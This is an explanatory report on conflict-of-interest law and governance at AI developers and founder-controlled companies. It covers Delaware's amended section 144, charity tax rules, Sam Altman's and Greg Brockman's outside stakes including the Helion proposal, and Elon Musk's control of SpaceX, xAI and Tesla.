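Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers a company's deals with its own directors and officers. It also covers deals with any other business in which one of them is a director, manager or shareholder, or has a financial interest. The old version provided only that the conflict did not by itself make a deal void. The Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) went much further. Since March 2025, directors and officers face neither damages nor a court order because of the conflict if the deal meets any one of these conditions:

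- The board or a committee knows the material facts and approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. Those facts include the person's stake and any part they played in proposing or negotiating the deal. Approval takes a majority of the disinterested directors then serving.
- Shareholders with no stake in the deal approve it by a majority of the votes they cast, with full information and without coercion.
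- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Companies usually prefer approval by the board or a committee because it is quick and private. Fairness is the fallback for a deal that received neither kind of vote. Relying on it is expensive because the people who made the deal have to defend its price and how they reached it before a judge.

A disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. At a listed company such as Anthropic, the law presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to prove otherwise. OpenAI Group is not listed, so this presumption does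 not yet apply to its directors.

Interested directors count toward the quorum, but their votes do not count toward section 144's condition for board approval. Suppose OpenAI Group wanted to buy something from a company that Altman part-owns, and none of the other eight directors had a stake. Under Delaware's default quorum, Altman and four colleagues could hold a valid meeting, and three votes would pass the motion. But section 144 requires a majority of all the disinterested directors then serving, including absent ones, so protecting the deal would take five of the eight, and only four would be at the meeting.

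The board could avoid this by sending the deal to a committee. On a committee of three disinterested directors, two votes are enough. If most of the board has a conflict, this kind of approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors. A committee also helps when a conflicted director needs to stay out of a decision. The board cannot then act by written consent, because every director must sign it, so it has to meet or use a committee.

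Deals that benefit a controlling stockholder have separate rules. Section 144 treats someone as a controlling stockholder if they meet any part of this test:

- They hold a majority of the votes in the election of directors, or of the directors who make up a voting majority of the board.
- They have a right to choose a majority of the board, by contract or otherwise.
- They hold at least a third of those votes and also have managerial authority, and together these give them the same power as a majority holder.

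The OpenAI Foundation clearly meets the test, because it appoints OpenAI Group's whole board. At Anthropic, the Trust appears to meet it by electing four directors, and the Founder LLC by holding 50.1% of the general vote. Altman does not meet it, because he has no voting stake of his own in OpenAI Group. Any deal between OpenAI and one of his companies therefore falls under the ordinary rules for directors and officers.

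To avoid a full fairness review, a controlling stockholder's deal must either go through a committee with the power to negotiate and reject it or be conditional on a vote of disinterested shareholders. Only a deal that takes the company private needs both. This considerably relaxed the rule in the Delaware Supreme Court's 2024 *Match Group* decision, which required both steps for any controlling stockholder's deal.

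According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), many people saw the amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving the state after unwelcome court decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments against a shareholder's challenge on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The court also approved their application to past deals, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). They do not apply to cases already in court by February 17, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). OpenAI's 2024 agreements with companies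 that Altman part-owned could therefore qualify for protection if disinterested directors properly approved them.

Despite this protection, a plaintiff can still argue that a deal violated the company's charter, its bylaws or a binding agreement with a government authority. That could matter at OpenAI, which promised in an agreement with California's attorney general to have conflict-of-interest policies and committees made up only of independent directors.

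### What charity law adds

The OpenAI Foundation's directors must follow further rules, because a charity may not exist to enrich its insiders. Federal tax law lets a public charity trade with insiders on fair terms. Under section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code, an insider who receives more than they gave owes a tax of 25% of the difference, and another 200% if they do not correct it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe a smaller tax. The terms are presumed reasonable if board or committee members without a conflict approved them in advance, relied on comparable prices and recorded their reasons at the time.

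Private foundations face a much stricter rule, which bans most deals with insiders even when the price favors the foundation. It does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which counts as a public charity.

The tax rule might not cover a deal made by OpenAI's business. It covers benefits provided through a corporation that the charity controls, meaning one in which the charity owns more than half of the stock by vote or by value. The Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group by value in October 2025 but elects all its directors, and the rule was not written for such a split. An outside company counts as an insider only if insiders together hold more than 35% of its votes. Altman owns roughly a third of the fusion company Helion, so whether Helion counts as an insider could depend on the holdings of other OpenAI insiders.

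Under state law, the Foundation's directors owe a broader duty to its mission and the public. Directors who sit on both boards receive yearly training meant to teach them that their duties are, in the words of the California Attorney General's agreement, "to the mission, not to private or other interests". The business's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, which is convenient but means the business helps teach directors how to supervise it.

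California's Corporations Code sets a stricter rule for charities incorporated in the state. Before such a charity makes a deal with one of its directors, its board must generally find, after a reasonable investigation, that the charity could not have got better terms elsewhere. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so the statute does not directly set its duties, but whether better terms are available elsewhere is a good question for any board considering a deal with its chief executive's own company.

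### Altman's holdings

On May 12, 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table gives the largest, along with two smaller or former holdings that came up in his testimony.

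| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity, 2024 and 2026 |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Payments inside ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing medicine) | $258 million | Joint research on proteins |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | A computing deal worth about $10 billion |
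| Reddit (social media) | Sold; worth over $600 million at its 2024 listing | A content partnership, May 2024 |

The other four were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, a device maker; Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs; and Software Applications, an AI software company that OpenAI bought in October 2025. When it announced that purchase, OpenAI disclosed that a fund linked to Altman held a passive stake, that two other executives had led the deal, and that independent committees of the board had approved it. This is roughly the procedure that section 144 encourages.

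The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict. The Cerebras contract is very large, but Altman's stake is tiny compared with the rest of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at about $4 billion. Helion has no revenue and has never supplied OpenAI with power, yet it makes up about two thirds of the value on the list.

To prevent such conflicts, boards of large companies typically bar top executives from taking big stakes in outside ventures and pay them mostly in company shares. OpenAI did neither. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and Mint reported that his salary was $66,000 in 2024. He has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a startup accelerator he used to run that owns OpenAI shares, according to AFP's *OpenAI*.

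This gives Altman lopsided incentives. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, he would gain roughly $31 million through his stake of about 31% in Helion and lose almost nothing through OpenAI. An executive with 1% of OpenAI would lose $1 million on the same deal.

Giving Altman shares would therefore cancel his gain from favouring Helion only if he owned about as large a percentage of OpenAI as he does of Helion. A grant of a few percent would give him a strong reason to care about OpenAI's overall value, but he would still profit from favouring Helion in any single deal. Selling his outside stakes, or barring OpenAI from doing business with those companies, would address the conflict more directly.

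Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI can also be defended, because a chief executive who does not get richer when the company's share price rises has less reason to hurry a model to market. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. But his outside investments weaken this argument. Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, attributed investors' interest in Helion to the electricity that AI data centres need. Someone with a billion-dollar stake in a power company gains if AI developers build more and faster, even if he owns no part of those developers.

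### The Helion proposal

Altman invested in Helion in 2015 and chaired its board from that year. He invested another $375 million in 2021. Helion said its seventh test machine, Polaris, was on track to produce a net surplus of electricity in 2024, but it missed that date. By early 2026, Helion was running short of cash.

Altman then proposed that OpenAI lead Helion's next funding round with about $500 million. The round would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its $5.4 billion valuation in a January 2025 funding round. Altman's $1.7 billion stake would have risen to about $11 billion ($1.7 billion × 35 ÷ 5.4), before dilution (the loss of percentage when a company issues new shares). Helion hoped to raise $1 billion in total, and if the $35 billion included that money, the stake would have been worth about $10.7 billion.

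OpenAI would have spent $500 million, and Altman's paper wealth would have risen by about $9 billion, 18 times as much. A funding round can do this because the price a few new investors pay for a small stake is used to value every other share. Altman could not have sold his whole stake at that price, but paper wealth is still useful. He has already pledged startup shares as security for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in other companies.

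OpenAI's staff reviewed the request and doubted that the technology was viable. OpenAI refused to invest but made a deal for electricity. In March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks for a guaranteed initial 12.5% of Helion's output, with 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035. The following month, Mint reported that OpenAI had obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, as much as 25 Hoover Dams generate. A right to buy commits OpenAI to much less than an investment would, particularly since Helion may never produce that much power.

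Helion, however, cited the contract in talks with other investors. Without OpenAI's money, it lowered its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, and in June 2026 it raised $465 million at $15.5 billion. Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, led the round, and OpenAI was not among the investors that Mathur named. Helion added $35 million in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*), amid doubts about whether it could supply Microsoft on schedule in 2028.

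| Valuation of Helion | Altman's stake before dilution |
| --- | --- |
| $5.4 billion (January 2025 round) | $1.7 billion |
| $35 billion (proposed round, with OpenAI) | About $11 billion |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026 round, without OpenAI) | About $4.9 billion |

At the June price, the shares OpenAI would have bought for $500 million would be worth only about $220 million, so the refusal looks wise. Altman's stake still gained about $3 billion on paper, assuming he neither bought nor sold. It is impossible to say how much of that gain came from the electricity contract, since Helion had also reported technical progress and investors were eager for anything that might power data centres. But it would be surprising if a famous customer's right to buy 50 gigawatts had added nothing.

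### What recusal covers

Altman testified that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. According to GeekWire, when Molo asked what that meant in practice, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which are only some of the stages of a deal.

| Stage | What Altman did | Within his definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting a deal | Asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion; later proposed the $500 million investment | No |
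| Arguing for it | Vouched to the board that Helion would be a good deal | No |
| Negotiating | Said he stayed out of the Helion talks; took part in the Reddit talks | No |
| Deciding to go ahead | Left it to others | Yes |
| Approving final terms | Left it to others | Yes |

Altman said of the 2024 Helion agreement that he "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He knew that the companies had made a second agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month. In a statement quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, he said he would keep his financial interest and so would "still be recused from negotiations". Leaving the board ended his duty of loyalty to Helion as a director, which had conflicted with his duty to OpenAI, but did not change what he stood to gain financially.

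Altman helped negotiate a $200 million data agreement with Reddit while he owned a large stake in the company. He said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that other people were in the room. The board kept final approval. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", but "supervised participation" would be more accurate, since a recused person normally leaves the room.

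None of this necessarily breaks Delaware law. Section 144 lets an interested officer start or negotiate a deal but requires them to disclose that involvement, and it relies on disinterested directors to reject bad proposals. If the directors knew about Altman's stakes and a majority of those without a conflict approved the terms, the section probably protects the agreements.

Recusal works less well when the proposal comes from the chief executive, because the people who evaluate it usually work for him, and he still decides most of their promotions and budgets. Some OpenAI employees avoided a Slack channel about the Helion investment because they feared their comments might end up in court. The chief executive also sets the company's priorities. Altman acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, including while he chaired a company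 that hoped to sell energy.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that employees had doubts about a deal its chief executive had proposed, and the company refused it even though it could have made him billions. It is unclear whether the board, a committee or other managers made that decision, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI has a reliable check or happened to have people in the right jobs who were willing to refuse.

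Recusal at OpenAI also has no effect on a deal between two other parties. Mint reported, citing an unnamed source, that while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to join Helion's January 2025 funding round, and it did. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment, so no OpenAI director had to vote on it. SoftBank may have invested because it liked Helion, but a company that wants to invest in OpenAI has an obvious reason to please its chief executive. Section 144 deals poorly with favours he receives from third parties.

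Altman's other proposals had the same weakness at the start. In summer 2025 he suggested that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office, Hydrazine, had invested. The talks later ended. OpenAI did invest in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company he co-founded. He sits on its board but, according to his spokesperson, owns none of it, so his conflict there is one of divided loyalty rather than financial interest.

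### Brockman's stakes

Unlike Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a large financial stake in the company. He told the court on May 4, 2026, that it was worth almost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him about $300 million. He therefore has a strong financial reason to oppose both wasteful spending on somebody else's startup and a long delay in releasing a model.

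Brockman also has holdings that overlap with Altman's. He owned Cerebras shares at several times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the chip maker, and he has a stake in Helion. OpenAI's deals with either company therefore involve two interested officers, and the directors who approve them need to know about both officers' interests. Brockman's Helion shares would probably also count towards the 35% threshold in the charity tax rule, because he chaired the nonprofit's board until November 2023 and anyone with substantial influence over a charity in the previous five years remains an insider.

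Brockman also owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. Altman gave him the stake as compensation, according to an email from Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's fortune. Birchall thought the arrangement might give Brockman "greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When Musk's lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

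Birchall worked for Musk, so he was not a neutral judge of the arrangement. But his concern matches the test in Section 144, which counts a financial relationship with an interested person as material if it would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. Brockman is no longer a director, so he has no vote on these deals. In 2023, however, he chaired the board while it was trying to assess Altman's private interests, and he shared in some of them.

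### OpenAI's policy and the questions from outside

The 2023 directors felt they knew too little about Altman's investments. The board that replaced them said it had strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review possible conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman, but it did not publish the details. California's October 2025 agreement requires "robust" policies but does not define the word.

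Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to the Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. The former directors were describing an earlier period, so their account does not contradict Taylor's. If both accounts are right, the new policy has kept the board better informed.

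Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's private conflict-of-interest policy limits what a conflicted executive may propose, whether it covers family holdings such as Hydrazine's, or whether it deals with requests to OpenAI's own investors. The Helion, Stoke Space and SoftBank episodes exposed these gaps in what is publicly known. A private policy can work well, because the directors who apply it know what is in it, but publishing the rules would reveal no trade secrets.

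The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on May 8 that it was investigating whether nonprofits' investments in startups artificially raised the value of companies in which their executives held stakes. It asked for a briefing from the officer who oversees the audit committee's work on conflicts. It also asked for all documents since 2015 on the audit committee and on OpenAI's conflict policies by May 22.

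The committee's concern about "funds donated for charitable purposes" only partly fits the Helion case, because OpenAI has raised well over $100 billion from investors and only a small fraction of that amount from donors. The Foundation would still have had an interest in the outcome, because it owns about a quarter of the business. If OpenAI had invested at the $35 billion valuation and then marked its shares down to the June price, the Foundation's share of the $280 million loss would have been about $70 million, more than the $41 million it gave away in 2025.

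On May 12, ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. They pointed out that their states' pension funds would be exposed to OpenAI's shares after a listing. According to Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, they wanted OpenAI's filings to disclose:

- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in the future;
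- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's participation in something that benefited such a company, and how the board reviewed it;
- the circumstances of his removal in 2023, including the board's findings on his candour and outside investments, and what OpenAI has done since;
- the arrangements for managing his conflicts after the listing.

The attorneys general also argued that, because Altman has no direct equity, his interests have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance. The SEC declined to comment. All ten attorneys general are Republicans, as is the House committee's chairman, James Comer, who had supported Musk's work on cutting government spending. Both letters relied heavily on the same newspaper investigation, so they are not independent evidence that Altman did anything wrong. Their requests are still sensible, especially the one about transactions he sought,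 because it would cover proposals that OpenAI rejected.

Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by the end of June. A public filing would have to describe many of its deals with insiders, but not ordinarily an investment that never happened.

### Directors' own companies and shares

Outside directors have conflicts too, partly because boards recruit people who run businesses and most large businesses now buy AI. Vélez's and Vince's banks are OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose app Poe offers OpenAI's models alongside competitors'.

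A routine software contract rarely needs a board vote and may be too small to impair anyone's judgment. Decisions about what to release, and to whom, are harder to handle. A director whose company's products run on OpenAI's models would be affected if OpenAI withdrew a model for safety reasons, raised its prices or launched a competing product. None of these is a deal between OpenAI and the director's company, so section 144 does not squarely cover them, and the board has to decide whether the director should recuse themselves.

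Some directors also own shares in the developer. Financial Express took these figures from Anthropic's prospectus, and the values are based on the offer price of $83.

| Anthropic director | Shares before the listing | Approximate value | Interest in buying more at the listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $0.8 million | Up to $300 million, through a donor-advised fund |
| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | $0.8 million | Up to $3 million, with his wife, through a trust |
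| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $14.6 million | None stated |
| Yasmin Razavi | None in her own name | – | None stated |

The indications of interest did not oblige anyone to buy. Hastings's figure is the largest but probably the least troubling, because a donor-advised fund is a charitable account and he cannot take the money back, though he might still care how much the fund has to give away. Funds of Razavi's firm, Spark Capital, own Anthropic shares, so the firm's interest is much bigger than the table shows.

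The directors the Trust elects can thus own shares, although its trustees have no financial stake. These directors include Liddell and Narasimhan, who made up the safety and risk committee in October 2026. If they recommended a delay and the share price fell 10%, Narasimhan would lose about $1.5 million. That is not much for the chief executive of one of the world's largest drug companies, and many investors would want directors to own shares. It is still odd that a committee member could lose money this way, because the committee exists partly to recommend caution even when it is expensive for the company.

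Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, a material interest does not include a benefit that shareholders generally share. An executive with a stake in a supplier therefore has a conflict of interest in a contract with that supplier, but a founder with $20 billion of Anthropic stock legally has none in a vote on whether to release a model that would raise the share price. This rule rests on the assumption that the founder's interests match the company's. When a decision could harm people who own no shares, the most important conflict is between their interests and the shareholders', and the rule does not cover it. A developer that wanted a safety committee without a financial interest in the share price would have to write its own rule, for instance by paying members in cash and barring them from buying shares.

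## Founder-controlled companies and deals between them

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the founders choose the directors, rather than a foundation or trust, because most of their shares carry ten votes each. Anthropic's founders get a similar result from a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. Unlike that share, ten-vote shares require their owner to keep a real stake in the company, though it can be small.

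### How 9% of the stock can outvote the rest

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 91, with ten votes each, and other shareholders own the remaining 909, with one vote each. The founder has 910 votes to the others' 909, and so holds a majority with 9.1% of the capital. In general, a founder whose shares carry *k* votes each needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the stock to hold a majority of the votes. That threshold is a third with two votes per share and an eleventh with ten.

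The founder can keep control with even less stock if the company also has shares without votes. About 45% of Alphabet's stock is non-voting Class C, so the founder needs only an eleventh of the other 55%, or 5% of the whole company.

Ten-vote shares usually turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them. Early investors tend to sell while founders keep their shares, so a founder's voting power can rise over time without the founder buying more stock. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, note that this happened at Facebook. Other early holders also had ten-vote shares when the company listed in 2012, but Mark Zuckerberg now has nearly all of those that remain.

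| Company | Founders' share of the stock | Founders' share of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Musk, about 46% | 82.4%, or 84.4% with his options |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together, about 6% | 52.7% |

The voting figures date from spring 2026, with SpaceX's adjusted for its share sale. The stock percentages follow from the companies' share counts.

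### SpaceX

Musk could lose his performance awards and still control SpaceX. About a fifth of the company's votes come from 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote, although they vest only if he meets performance and other conditions.

Musk could also sell most of his stock and still choose a majority of the board. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of nine. This right has no end date and lasts as long as any Class B share exists. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when sold, so Musk's sales would shrink the class. Other people held about 384 million Class B shares in May 2026. If they kept theirs, Musk could go on electing five directors with slightly more than that number, or about 3% of the company, though he would lose control of the other four seats.

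At most founder-controlled companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive, but at SpaceX only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. "This provision is not common," Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie. Controlling shareholders usually rely instead on their power to replace the board. Overseers of public funds wrote to SpaceX that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself, according to Fortune (2026).

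SpaceX's directors therefore couldn't fire their CEO as OpenAI's board did in 2023. SpaceX also lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting or notice, and Musk holds enough votes to remove every other director this way on his own.

SpaceX's board still approves budgets, share issues and large contracts. It could also refuse to release a model, and the refusal would stand until Musk replaced the directors who voted against release. An audit committee of independent directors reviews most deals above $120,000 with directors, executives and large shareholders, and a member with a stake in a deal may not take part in reviewing it. SpaceX adopted this policy when it went public, after buying xAI.

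### Meta and Alphabet

Meta's board has more of the usual powers. It can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive by an ordinary vote, and 11 of the 12 directors nominated in 2026 counted as independent, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Only independent directors sit on the committee that handles pay and nominations. But every director serves a one-year term, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who is re-elected. If the board dismissed him, he could elect directors who would reinstate him. He could sell about a third of his stock and keep this power.

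In 2026 a shareholder proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share and suggested phasing out unequal voting over seven years. PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, gives the text in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The proposal won 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Assuming Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two thirds of the other votes cast were in favour. Meta's board opposed the change, arguing that the unequal voting structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

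At Alphabet, neither Larry Page nor Sergey Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so they control the company only while they agree. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both among its ten director nominees, but Sundar Pichai is chief executive and John Hennessy is chair. The board can dismiss Pichai in the ordinary way, and he lacks the votes to prevent it, so the main question is whether both founders would support the dismissal.

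PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records a nearly identical proposal at Alphabet. In June 2026 it won about 31% of all votes cast, and roughly 73% of those cast by shareholders other than Page and Brin. At both companies, most outside votes opposed the founders' extra voting power, but the voting structure did not change.

### What Texas law changes

Founders can outvote other shareholders in any state, but in Delaware a small shareholder can still sue. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* recounts how a holder of nine Tesla shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package, worth $56 billion, and a judge cancelled it. Delaware's Supreme Court reinstated the package in late 2025. By then Musk had moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas, as he had SpaceX's in February 2024.

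Texas rewrote parts of its company law in 2025, and SpaceX's bylaws adopt nearly every option that the changes offer to management.

| Question | Delaware | SpaceX in Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can sue directors on the company's behalf? | Generally any shareholder, however small | Holders of 3% of the shares, about $53 billion at the offer price |
| When are directors and officers safe from damages over a deal in which one of them has an interest? | If disinterested directors or shareholders approved it, or if it was fair | Unless the challenger proves a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |
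| Where does the case go? | Usually the Court of Chancery | The Texas Business Court or, failing that, arbitration, with no jury and no class action |

Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach 3%, but few could reach it alone. Valor Equity Partners could, since its funds own about 3.8% of SpaceX. But Valor is unlikely to sue, because its founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director and the firm leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion in total.

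At SpaceX, anyone who wants shareholders to vote on a proposal must also have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. These requirements might keep SpaceX's shareholders from putting any proposals on the ballot, whereas Meta's shareholders put ten on theirs in 2026.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint, "They're essentially closing off every possible avenue." Shareholders can still sell, and courts may not enforce all of these restrictions. A federal judge has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but nobody has yet challenged the rule on proposals in court. SpaceX concedes that its plan to send federal securities claims to a state court is untested.

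### From X to xAI to SpaceX

Musk has used his control to combine his companies. The deals in the table came within eleven months of one another, and he was on both sides of each.

| Date | Deal | Price | Musk's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 28, 2025 | xAI buys X, formerly Twitter | $33 billion in xAI shares, after $12 billion of debt | Shareholder, director and officer of both |
| January 2026 | Tesla buys xAI preferred shares | $2 billion | Chief executive of Tesla and of xAI |
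| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | $250 billion in SpaceX shares | Chief executive of both |

Musk announced the X deal himself and valued xAI at $80 billion. Reuters reported at the time that he had not asked investors for their approval. Both companies were private, and no outside buyer had bid for either. The price was in shares, so its fairness depended on the ratio between the two valuations. A higher value for X relative to xAI favoured those who had helped Musk buy Twitter in 2022 over xAI's newer investors.

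In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on whether the company should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes supported the investment, about 916 million opposed it, and another 473 million abstained. Tesla's rules counted abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed. Tesla invested anyway two months later and said it paid the same price as other investors in the funding round.

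SpaceX then valued itself at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Tesla's stake became 19 million SpaceX shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the price in SpaceX's June prospectus, so its shareholders did well on paper. The prospectus's chapter on dealings with insiders gives the merger's date but not its terms or who negotiated for each side. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that for accounting purposes Musk had moved assets between companies he already controlled. The exchange ratio still determined how much of the combined business each company's minority investors owned.

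In June, more than three quarters of the roughly $80 billion that SpaceX expected to raise was already committed, according to Fortune (2026). That money would repay debts to Valor, X and xAI's investors, and pay for radio spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar. Less than $18 billion was left for building AI data centres.

### What happened to xAI's board and public purpose

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its early filings listed him as the only director. The company had given up its benefit status by May 2024, CNBC reported more than a year later. Musk's first suit against OpenAI, which accused it of abandoning its mission, was still in court in May 2024.

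Since February 2026 xAI has been a subsidiary of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation with no public purpose in its charter. SpaceX can replace any member of xAI's board. xAI has never had the kind of independent oversight, though imperfect, that OpenAI and Anthropic built.

A suit by a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, illustrates the consequence, if his account is accurate. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, rejected the safeguards Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba then fired him shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Where one person controls the company, employees have no one else to turn to if a safety concern doesn't reach that person.

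### Tesla's shareholders and the rival company

In June 2024, Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware on the company's behalf, accusing its board of letting Musk found a competitor, xAI. According to Euronews' *Tesla shareholders sue Musk for diverting resources to xAI* (2024), they alleged that Musk had moved scarce staff from Tesla to xAI and diverted thousands of Nvidia chips meant for Tesla to X. Quartz's *Tesla shareholders just sued Elon Musk for 'brazen disloyalty'* identifies the plaintiffs as two individuals and a Cleveland pension fund for bakers and truck drivers.

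The plaintiffs' most useful evidence was a January 2024 post by Musk. He wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI without about 25% of its votes, and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. Tesla has only one share class, and he owned much less than 25% of the shares. In the plaintiffs' view, he was using a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla's shareholders as a bargaining chip.

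SpaceX's charter makes a similar claim very hard to bring. It lets Musk own or run businesses that compete with SpaceX, and he has no duty to offer the company an opportunity unless he received it solely in his role there. The exemption also covers the other directors.

xAI is also a Tesla customer. It bought about $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla between the start of 2024 and April 2026, including $269 million of Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries, in April alone. SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla rose from $4 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025. The prospectus states that SpaceX's own contracts with Tesla are on terms at least as good as outsiders would get, but makes no such statement about xAI's.

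### A merger with Tesla

In October 2026 SpaceX and Tesla confirmed they were considering a deal. Combined, they would be worth about $3.5 trillion. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX's committee was evaluating a combination, while Tesla described its committee's task as "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX.

Musk owns nearly a fifth of Tesla and just under half of SpaceX, so he would gain overall from a price that favors SpaceX. If the terms moved $10 billion of value from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would lose about $2 billion on his Tesla shares and gain about $4.6 billion on his SpaceX shares.

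Musk cannot join the committees' talks because of this conflict. He called the arrangement an "odd kabuki dance", according to International Business Times Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). He also endorsed the merger on the earnings call where he disclosed the committees. The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026) reports that the endorsement alarmed some people involved, who remembered Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016.

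Tesla bought SolarCity, a struggling rooftop solar company founded by Musk's cousins, without using an independent committee. Musk owned about 22% of both companies. Shareholders sued, arguing that he controlled Tesla despite his minority stake. Tesla's other directors settled for $60 million, and the courts upheld the deal after years of litigation. However, the Delaware Supreme Court noted that the lack of a committee, along with Musk's involvement in the deal and public support for it, was evidence of unfair dealing.

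This time, SpaceX and Tesla have set up committees of directors to negotiate their possible merger. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* names Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX, and Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla. Ira Ehrenpreis, who sits on both boards, is on neither committee. All five committee members have long-standing ties to Musk, according to Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. One person close to the talks told the Financial Times it would be naive to think the deal could be designed, negotiated and completed without Musk.

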